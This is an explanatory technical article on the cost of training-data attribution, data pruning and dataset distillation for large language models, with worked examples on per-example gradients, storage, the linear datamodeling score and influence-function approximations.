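# Gradient-based data pruning, training-data attribution and dataset distillation for large language models: what they cost and how they are approximated

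## What do pruning, attribution and distillation try to find out about training data?

A large language model gets its abilities from training data such as web pages, books, code and conversations. Data pruning, training-data attribution and dataset distillation are three families of methods for working out which of that data matters. Data pruning drops the training examples that seem least useful and trains on the rest. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output of the model. Dataset distillation constructs a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as well as the full one. In principle, researchers could answer all of these questions by retraining the model on different data and comparing the results. This is too expensive for a large model, so most of the research concerns approximations and how far to trust them.

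### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

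The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter, that is, how fast the loss would rise if each parameter went up a little. Training moves the parameters the other way in many small steps. At each step the program draws a batch of B examples and applies the update rule

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_k)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, z for a training example, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each term in the sum is a per-example gradient: the derivative of the loss on one training example with respect to every model parameter, a vector as long as the model is large. Ordinary training needs only the total. Attribution, and many kinds of pruning, need the separate terms.

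Some attribution methods need several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson*, which describes an open-source attribution library, that the developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a vast general corpus. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning, the second and much smaller stage, adjusts the pretrained model on a narrower dataset, such as a set of instructions and good responses.

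Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. In place of a layer's weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) hold 65,536 in total. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. LoRA suits attribution because a per-example gradient need only cover the added matrices.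 However, such gradients can trace behaviour only to the fine-tuning data, because the added matrices were not trained on the pretraining corpus.

### One wrong answer, three questions

Suppose that someone asks a model where Marie Curie was born and it answers "Paris". She was born in Warsaw.

An engineer who wants to know where the error came from has an attribution problem. The query is the model output or behaviour whose origins in the training data the engineer wants to find, here the answer "Paris", and the method should score every training document. A page that states the error outright may score high, but unlike a text search, attribution may also give a high score to a set of pages about other French scientists that never mention Curie's birth. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that retrieves training examples by their similarity to the query inside the model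 with a gradient-based method, LoGRA, on a model of seven billion parameters. A second language model rated the similarity method's examples as more relevant, at 2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale. But one more training step on the gradient-based examples raised the probability of the query's answer nearly four times as much as a step on the similarity method's examples.

Another engineer may only want training to cost less, and would use pruning to find examples that can be left out. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that a pretraining corpus may state a fact like Curie's birthplace in dozens of differently worded articles, and a model could presumably do without most of them. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, define the aim formally as finding the subset, containing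 at most a fraction 1 − α of the data, that gives the lowest expected loss on new examples after training. Here α is the pruning ratio. The natural baseline is a random subset of the same size. Random selection can be competitive in large datasets with many redundant examples, though it tends to fall behind when α goes above 90%.

Distillation has the same aim as pruning, but it replaces the N real examples with M synthetic ones, where M is far smaller than N. An optimiser adjusts the content of the synthetic examples until a model trained on them performs well. A distilled corpus might teach the model about Curie in a handful of artificial passages, but those passages wouldn't help identify who first wrote "Paris", because the optimiser produced their text.

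Pruning and attribution both rank real examples, but Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, distinguish them by what they look for. Pruning looks for a set of examples that is sufficient for the task, whereas most attribution methods look for necessary examples, those without which performance would drop even if all the others remained. The two therefore treat duplicates differently. Given thirty equally good pages about Curie, many pruning methods keep one and discard the rest as redundant, while an attribution method tends to give all thirty similar scores. A low attribution score for one query is thus a poor reason to delete a document, and a document kept by pruning did not necessarily cause any particular model behavior.

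### The ideal answer and its price

The simplest exact meaning of "this document contributed to that answer" is the leave-one-out effect: the change in a model's behaviour when one example is removed and the model is retrained. With the loss on a query q as the behaviour, it is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) = L(q;\, \theta_{-z}) - L(q;\, \theta)$$

where θ are the parameters after training on everything and θ₋z those after training on everything except z. A positive value means that the query's loss went up without z, so z had been helping the model to produce that output. If the output is "Paris", a large positive value points to a culprit.

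This definition applies to any kind of model and is easy to understand, but it requires a lot of computation. Scoring n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full set and one for each omitted example. For a modest fine-tuning job that takes one hour on 100,000 examples, that means 100,001 hours, or more than eleven years on the same machine. The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could share them, but the total computation would be the same.

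Even that estimate is too optimistic, because training is partly random. Training shuffles the data and often starts from random parameters, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of one document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) demonstrates this on a small network that predicts properties of concrete. Across retrainings with different random seeds, the outputs varied widely, and the spread was similar whichever example was removed, so the correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects was close to zero. The effects were visible only in averages over a very large number of runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating one effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes a number of models proportional to 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many models.

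Li and colleagues did this retraining on a small scale. They trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 sequences and chose 50 of those sequences to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. To reduce noise, all runs with the same seed used the same starting parameters and data order, and removing a sequence just made its batch one sequence smaller. Testing all 1,024 sequences the same way would have taken 51,250 runs.

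Duplicates also upset the leave-one-out effect. Suppose that exactly two pages, word for word the same, taught the model "Paris", and that either would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so both have an effect of zero, although removing both would correct the answer. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, handles this case better. It averages the effect of adding z over every subset D of the other examples, with equal weight for each size of subset:

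$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{D \subseteq \mathcal{D}\setminus z} \binom{n-1}{|D|}^{-1} \big[L(q;\theta_D) - L(q;\theta_{D\cup z})\big]$$

For the twin pages, the formula averages two cases. A page has the whole effect when it is added to a corpus without its twin and no effect when the twin is already there, so each page receives half the credit. This seems right. But the formula requires a model trained on every possible subset of the documents, which means up to 2ⁿ models for n documents. That is more than a million models for 20 documents, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

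Sampling reduces the number of training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a scheme by Feldman and Zhang that trains a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compares the average loss of the models trained with a given example to that of the models trained without it. Every run therefore helps estimate the effect of every example. For a set of 50,000 small images, Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need 50,001. That is still far too many for a model whose developer can barely afford to train it once.

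### Two standard tests

A method that avoids retraining still has to be checked against actual retraining, usually on a small model. The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *TRAK*, arguing that a useful attribution method should predict what a model would do if it had trained on a different part of the data. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, which assumes that effects are additive. That assumption fails in some cases, such as the twin pages above.

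In an invented example, a method scores four documents, A to D, at 5, 3, 1 and −2 for the answer "Paris". A positive score means that the document makes the answer more likely. To test the scores, a tester draws four subsets of two documents, retrains the model several times on each subset, and records the average probability of "Paris" for each.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability of "Paris" | Actual rank |
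|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A, D | 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.11 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences sum to 2. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. A perfect ordering would score 1, and random orderings would average about 0. Only ranks count, so the scores can be in any unit. The final LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

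Four subsets are far too few, because swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers the score by 0.2. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained models. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, used 100 subsets and retrained on each between 5 and 100 times. The repeats matter because training noise lowers the score of any method, however good. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R retrainings per subset the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance caused by the choice of subset. For a small image classifier they estimated λ at 3.43, so by their formula a flawless method would reach only about 0.77 with the customary five retrainings. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia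 text λ was 0.39 and the maximum about 0.96. LDS values from different settings are therefore hard to compare. Vary and colleagues propose retraining twice per subset, estimating the noise from the disagreement between the two runs, and correcting for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The LDS relies on random subsets, so it gives little information about what would happen if every page supporting a fact were removed, and no correction fixes this. If thirty pages support a fact, a random half of the corpus will contain about fifteen of them, and the model will probably learn the fact from every such subset.

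Counterfactual removal tests that directly by deleting the top-ranked examples, retraining the model and measuring the change. Li and colleagues did this for ten queries on a corpus of 232,585 text blocks, again with GPT2-small. Deleting the 128 blocks that their method ranked highest for a query, about one in 1,800, raised the perplexity on that query (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 0.87. Deleting the top 1% raised it by 2.87, and deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1. Part of the larger increases would have occurred whichever blocks were removed, because a smaller corpus means fewer training steps when the number of passes over the data is fixed.

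Attribution scores can be tested by comparing the effect of deleting the top-scoring data with that of deleting an equal amount at random. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text, and scored every token for its contribution to the model's performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

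One can also remove the data first. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) train one model with every sentence that has a chosen property, such as a certain grammatical construction, and another with those sentences filtered out. When only the first model gets a test sentence right, the researchers know that the filtered sentences were responsible and can check whether the attribution scores identify those sentences.

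### What the shortcuts need

Methods that avoid retraining replace it with calculus, and the calculus has its own costs, of which three come up again and again.

These methods most often need per-example gradients. Attribution methods typically compare the query's gradient with that of each training example, and many pruning scores also start from the training examples' gradients. These gradients must all be computed, or saved and reloaded, and each has one entry per model parameter unless it is shortened.

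Influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients without retraining, also need the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This matrix has one row and one column per parameter. A gradient gives the direction in which one example pushes the parameters, but equal pushes do not move the trained model equally far, because the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The inverse Hessian accounts for this difference in curvature.

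The last is derivatives through training. A document that appears early in a run affects every later step, so calculating the exact effect of a slight change in the document's weight means propagating derivatives backwards from the final model through each update. Bae and colleagues explain that this requires the parameters from every step, not just a few checkpoints. The most direct form of distillation needs the same derivatives, because it improves a synthetic example by calculating how the finished model would have changed had the example been slightly different.

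## What does it cost to compute and keep a gradient for every training example?

A per-example gradient has one number per parameter, so it takes up about as much space as the model itself. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the gradient of one example at 16 gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters, assuming half precision, a common format that uses two bytes per number. The example may be a conversation of a few hundred words, which takes up a few kilobytes as text.

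### Storage

The total grows quickly even for small datasets. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, estimate that 10,000 gradients from a model with seven billion parameters would need about 140 terabytes. Many fine-tuning sets are far larger than that. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe a public fine-tuning mixture with 939,344 prompts. OLMo 2, a family of open models, learned from adapted versions of the same mixture, and its 32-billion-parameter member needs 62.4 gigabytes per gradient, even without the embeddings and the output layer. One such gradient for every prompt in the original mixture would come to

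$$939{,}344 \times 62.4\ \text{GB} \approx 58.6\ \text{million GB},$$

or 58.6 petabytes.

LoRA makes the gradients much easier to store. If each gradient took 35 megabytes, the size of Hu and colleagues' LoRA checkpoint for GPT-3, the whole Tülu mixture would need about 33 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives.

### Computation

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the parameters. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. The backward pass calculates two things for each layer: how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs. Each costs about another two operations. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) gives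 these figures, leaving out the multiplications inside the attention mechanism because they are usually much smaller. The total for P parameters and D tokens is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

It rises to 8PD if the program saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass.

Computing the gradient of every example in a fine-tuning set once takes about as much compute as one more epoch of fine-tuning, meaning one more pass over the data. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus is about as expensive as pretraining itself, which cost millions of dollars for the models of that time.

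Two things can multiply this cost. A method that uses several checkpoints requires a separate pass for each. If the program keeps no gradients, each new batch of queries also requires another pass. With K checkpoints and Q batches of queries, the cost becomes

$$C \approx 6PD \times K \times Q.$$

Five checkpoints and ten batches of queries would cost as much as fifty epochs of training.

Still, a single pass over a fine-tuning set is feasible. Heo and colleagues found that one Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre GPU, took between 0.056 and 0.247 seconds, depending on the model, to compute the gradient for a document of about 500 tokens, compress it and save it to disk. The table extends their measurements to 939,344 examples of that length.

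| OLMo 2 model | One full gradient | All full gradients | Time to compute and compress them on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 GB | 2.0 PB | 15 hours |
| 7B | 13.0 GB | 12.2 PB | 26 hours |
| 13B | 25.4 GB | 23.8 PB | 38 hours |
| 32B | 62.4 GB | 58.6 PB | 64 hours |

Anyone who can fine-tune a model of this size can easily spare one GPU for less than three days, but very few organisations could set aside 58.6 petabytes of storage. Storage is therefore the harder problem for fine-tuning data, while for pretraining data it is hard both to compute the gradients and to store them.

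### Why ordinary training does not produce these gradients

Training runs a forward and backward pass over every example but never forms per-example gradients. *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019) explains that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for the backward pass, directly computes the gradient summed over the batch. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the program puts the inputs of all the examples into one large matrix. A single matrix multiplication then computes all the examples' contributions to the weight gradient and adds them together, and the separate contributions cannot be recovered from the sum.

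For a model with eight billion parameters and a batch of 32 examples, storing only the sum of the gradients takes 16 gigabytes, instead of the 512 needed to store each gradient separately.

The obvious way to get a separate gradient for each example is to run backpropagation on one example at a time. This takes the same number of operations but uses a GPU less efficiently, because a GPU is fastest when it applies the same weights to many examples at once. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) calls this the naive approach and describes a better one that uses quantities the ordinary backward pass already computes.

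### The factorised form

Consider a linear layer with N_i inputs and N_o outputs. At token position t it receives a vector a_t and returns z_t = W a_t. Let g_t be the derivative of the example's loss with respect to z_t. By the chain rule, the example's gradient for this layer is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^\top,$$

where T is the number of tokens. Every term is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a full matrix. The program can therefore keep the vectors a_t and g_t for each example and put off the multiplication, perhaps for good. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, which describes a software library for attribution on large models, call the pair of vectors the factorised gradient and the finished matrix the materialised one. Both contain exactly the same information. *R&B* (2025), a method for balancing the mixture of training data, uses the same decomposition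 to get per-example gradients from one backward pass over a batch.

The factorised gradient takes T(N_i + N_o) numbers and the materialised one N_i × N_o. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a sequence of 512 tokens, that is

$$512 \times (4096 + 4096) \approx 4.2\ \text{million} \quad\text{against}\quad 4096 \times 4096 \approx 16.8\ \text{million}.$$

The factors are four times smaller here. They grow with the length of the text, though, while the matrix stays the same size, and the two are equal at

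$$T = \frac{N_i N_o}{N_i + N_o} = 2048\ \text{tokens}.$$

Beyond that length, the factors take more space than the full gradient. The break-even length is greater for wider layers. The largest layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, measure 5,120 by 27,648, so their factors stay smaller up to 4,320 tokens, and at 512 tokens they take about an eighth of the space. The exact form is very useful while a computation is running, but even an eightfold reduction in every layer would leave more than seven petabytes to store for the Tülu mixture.

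Some tasks need only the length (norm) of each gradient, which can also be computed from the factors. Differentially private training, for example, scales down gradients that are too long to limit how much any one example can affect the model. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) shows how to compute these lengths for text sequences without building the gradients, a technique called ghost clipping. For the embedding layer of GPT-2, this reduces memory use at least 22-fold in theory. Ghost clipping is still in use, for instance in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026).

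### Why dot products get expensive for long texts

Attribution methods mostly compare gradients by their dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The factors allow this without building either matrix. For training example i and query j, the dot product for one layer is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{s=1}^{T_j} \langle a_t^{(i)}, a_s^{(j)}\rangle \, \langle g_t^{(i)}, g_s^{(j)}\rangle.$$

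The double sum pairs every token position in one text with every position in the other. If both texts have T tokens, there are T² pairs, so doubling T quadruples the work.

In the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, two sequences of 512 tokens give 262,144 pairs. Each pair requires two dot products of length 4,096, or about 2.1 billion multiplications in total. Building the training example's matrix takes about 8.6 billion, but comparing it with a query's matrix then takes only 16.8 million. For a single query, using the factors takes fewer multiplications. At four queries the two methods are about equal, and from five on building the matrix takes fewer. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, even a single comparison through the factors takes as many multiplications as building the matrix.

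Long texts cause the same problem when only the gradients' norms are needed. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) avoids this by computing each example's gradient matrix for a layer as an intermediate step in computing the ordinary weight gradient. The extra work, as a share of the full forward and backward pass, then does not depend on text length.

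Neither form always needs fewer operations, so dattri-LLM estimates the count for both, for each layer and each kind of calculation, and uses the form with the lower estimate. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M (410 million parameters) with one query and texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was never more than about 2.8% slower than the better of the two fixed options. Always building the matrices took 16 to 50% longer for texts of up to 512 tokens, and at 32 tokens it needed 4.8 times as much memory. Always using the factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

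With the factors, the program can also skip computing the summed weight gradient in the backward pass if the model is not being trained at the same time. In theory, this removes two of the six operations per parameter and token. The measured saving was smaller, as runs that computed the weight gradients took only 7 to 19% longer than runs that skipped them.

### Streaming or storing

Gradient retrieval means getting per-example gradients for scoring, either by recomputing them or by loading them from a gradient store, a saved collection that can be reused for many queries. Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, supports both methods.

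In streaming, the program computes a training example's gradient, compares it with the query gradients held in memory, records the scores and discards the gradient. With 100 queries, the scores for the whole Tülu mixture would take less than 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Quirke and colleagues point out that streaming can handle arbitrarily large training sets with little storage and without lossy compression.

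Adding queries to a pass takes little extra arithmetic. Computing the gradient of a 512-token sequence takes about 6 × 512 = 3,072 operations per parameter, while comparing it with one query gradient takes about two once both have been computed in full. Memory runs out much sooner, because each full query gradient is nearly as large as the model. When Liu and colleagues went from one query to 16 with full gradients on Pythia-410M, peak memory rose from 11 to 31 gigabytes, while run time rose only from 45 to 58 seconds. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* handled hundreds of queries per pass on much larger models, but only by compressing the query gradients.

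The drawback of streaming is that the queries must be known in advance. An engineer who asks this week why the model said "Paris" and next week why it got a date wrong has to make two full passes over the training data. If the gradients are stored, the second question requires only computing the new query's gradient and searching the saved ones. Building the store takes about one pass plus the time to write the gradients, so it can save compute overall as early as the second batch of queries.

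Storing full gradients would be pointless even with unlimited disk space. At ten gigabytes per second, reading one 62.4-gigabyte gradient takes more than six seconds, about 25 times as long as Heo and colleagues needed to compute and compress one. Practical stores therefore hold compressed gradients, which lose some information. Heo and colleagues compress each gradient to 115.6 kilobytes. At that size, the Tülu mixture would need about 109 gigabytes, plus some matrices that all the examples share.

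A store of gradients is also valid for only one set of model parameters. If the developer trains the model further, the gradients change and the store is out of date. A method that uses five checkpoints therefore needs five stores.

Both libraries can reduce the extra computation by saving per-example gradients during a training run, which makes the necessary passes anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that this makes the run 17% longer in Bergson. Because training changes the parameters at every step, each saved gradient comes from a slightly different model. These gradients suit methods that follow the course of training, but a method that compares all the examples at the final checkpoint still needs a separate pass.

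Using gradients as soon as they are computed takes longer than saving them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model and, at every step, dropped the half of the batch whose gradients agreed least with that of a target example. Selection lengthened each step from 89 to 146 milliseconds, or by 64%, so it has to improve the model enough to justify the extra time.

### Measured speeds

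Liu and colleagues ran dattri-LLM and three other libraries on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, using Qwen models from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters and 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. The simplest method they timed, GradDot, scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. With GradDot, dattri-LLM processed 613 sequences per second on the smallest model, 49.9 at 14 billion parameters and 6.9 at 110 billion. Between the last two, model size grows 7.5-fold and speed falls 7.2-fold, close to what the rule of six operations predicts. Among the smaller models, speed falls more slowly than size grows, presumably because smaller models leave more of the hardware idle.

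At 6.9 sequences per second, the four GPUs process about 3,500 tokens per second. They would take a little over three days to process a fine-tuning set of a billion tokens, and about nine years for a pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens. Adding GPUs shortens this almost in proportion, since groups of GPUs can each process their own share of the data without communicating. But dattri-LLM reached these speeds with lossy compression, using random projection to reduce each layer's gradient to a grid of 64 by 64 numbers.

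On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Its lead over Bergson on GradDot shrank as the models grew, from nearly nine times as fast at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 times as fast at 110 billion. Some of the differences in speed came from the settings, because each library ran with the largest batch it could handle and not all of them shortened the gradients in the same way.

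In a second comparison, on Pythia-410M with one GPU and equal batch sizes, the times were closer. With full gradients and one query, scoring 1,024 sequences by GradDot took 45 seconds with dattri-LLM, 50 with Kronfluence (another attribution library) and 53 with Bergson. With shortened gradients, Bergson was slightly faster, at 39 seconds to 41. The forward and backward pass takes up most of this time, so any library that runs the model only once takes close to the same minimum time.

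Methods that also account for the curvature of the loss need much more computation than that minimum. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature using two small matrices with corrected eigenvalues. In the same test with full gradients, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds with EK-FAC, about five times as long as with GradDot. The gap was much wider for Bergson on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model because Bergson kept the curvature matrices at full size. It processed 39.8 sequences per second with GradDot and 0.5 with EK-FAC. Memory also limits the size of the model. On a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, the largest model Quirke and colleagues could process with Bergson had 72 billion parameters for GradDot but only 14 billion for EK-FAC.

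## Why can influence functions not be computed exactly for a large language model?

An influence function combines gradients with the inverse Hessian, and a large model's Hessian is too big to store or invert. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller problems, such as one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning. Most later researchers keep that paper's formula and look for ways to approximate the inverse with less computation.

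### From the weight of one example to its influence

Training minimises the average loss R(θ) over n examples. Let θ̂ be the parameters at the minimum. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum θ̂_ε the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

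If ε is small, the parameters move only a short distance Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂. The first term is then approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, and ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. In the second term, the movement of the parameters makes a difference of order ε², which is negligible. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, which cancels its share of the average. The resulting change in a query's loss is the dot product of the parameter change with the query gradient:

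$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The estimate's accuracy is easy to check for a model with one parameter, θ, that estimates the mean of some numbers. The loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)², so the second derivative is 1. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 changes the mean by (5 − 9)/3 = −1.33, to 3.67, but the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. In this model the formula always gives (n − 1)/n of the true change for n numbers, so it underestimates the change by a third with three numbers and by 0.1% with a thousand.

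### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that training has reached its minimum. A strictly convex loss is bowl-shaped and has at most one minimum. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction at that minimum, because otherwise the Hessian would have no inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of retraining for such a model with 7,840 parameters.

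The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient of the loss at the trained parameters, ∇R(θ̂), is not zero, and the derivation omits a term that matters.

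The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component in each direction by the curvature there. A curvature of 0.001 magnifies the component a thousandfold, a negative curvature reverses its sign, and a curvature of zero makes the division impossible. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) found negative eigenvalues after fine-tuning an image model with 300 million parameters. Among the 100 eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, the negative ones made up 7% of the total absolute value.

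The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of 0.001 magnifies a component 91 times instead of 1,000. Koh and Liang used this value for a small image classifier that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing parameters. The measured changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the predicted changes.

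### How curvature can reverse a ranking

In a model with two parameters, two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the query gradient is (1, 1). The plain dot products of the query gradient with the training gradients are 3 and 1, so GradDot ranks the first example higher.

To account for curvature, many methods use the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that they can build from gradients. Here it is the average of each training gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

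$$G = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With damping of 1, the curvatures are 5.5 and 1.5. The first example now scores 3/5.5 = 0.545 and the second 1/1.5 = 0.667, which reverses their ranking. The first example pushes the parameters harder, but in a direction where the loss rises more steeply, so they move less. Koh and Liang describe this as the training data's resistance to the change.

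Which example scores higher depends on the damping, λ. The scores are 3/(4.5 + λ) and 1/(0.5 + λ), which are equal at λ = 1.5. Above that, the first example is ahead again, and for very large λ the scores are close to the dot products divided by λ. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dependence on damping in a model with 560 million parameters. Its influence method was better than gradient dot products at finding the sentences that stated a given fact when damping was 10⁻⁶ or less, but at 10⁻⁴ most of the advantage was gone.

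### The size of the Hessian

For two parameters, the inverse takes two divisions. In general, a Hessian for d parameters has d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. The table shows the storage, at four bytes per entry, and the number of operations for three cases.

| What the matrix covers | Parameters | Storage | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT2-small layer, with gradients shortened 16-fold | 147,456 | 87 GB | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
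| One layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs | 16.8 million | 1.1 PB | 5 × 10²¹ |
| A whole model with eight billion parameters | 8 billion | 256 million TB | 5 × 10²⁹ |

The first case comes from Li and colleagues, who point out that just storing such a matrix takes more than 80 gigabytes. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the eight-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²³ operations. Inverting its Hessian would take about a million times as many.

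### Solving for one vector at a time

The influence formula needs only an inverse-Hessian-vector product, the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, rather than the inverse itself. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a program can compute s = H⁻¹∇L(q) once for each query and then take the dot product of s with every training gradient. For ten queries and a million training examples, this requires ten inverse-Hessian-vector products instead of a million.

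The conjugate gradient method is one way to compute H⁻¹v without forming H. It looks for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is H⁻¹v, and it uses H only through products with vectors. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of the vector, and automatic differentiation can compute it for one example with about as much computation as a gradient. An exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters. Far fewer usually give a good approximation, but each iteration goes through the whole training set.

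Koh and Liang therefore preferred LiSSA, an algorithm that needs only one example or a small batch per step. It starts from r₀ = v and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde H + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1},$$

where H̃ is the Hessian estimated from the current batch and α is a step size. After enough steps, αr_j approaches (H + λI)⁻¹v. The recursion is the matrix version of the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which converges only if 1 − a lies between −1 and 1.

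This condition makes LiSSA unstable. In a direction with damped curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αc. With α = 1 and the curvature of 5.5 from the two-parameter case, the error grows 4.5-fold at every step. A smaller α prevents this but slows progress in flat directions. If a network's damped curvatures ranged from 100 to 0.001 and α were 0.01, halving the error in the flattest direction would take about 69,000 steps. The random batches add noise, so users often average several runs.

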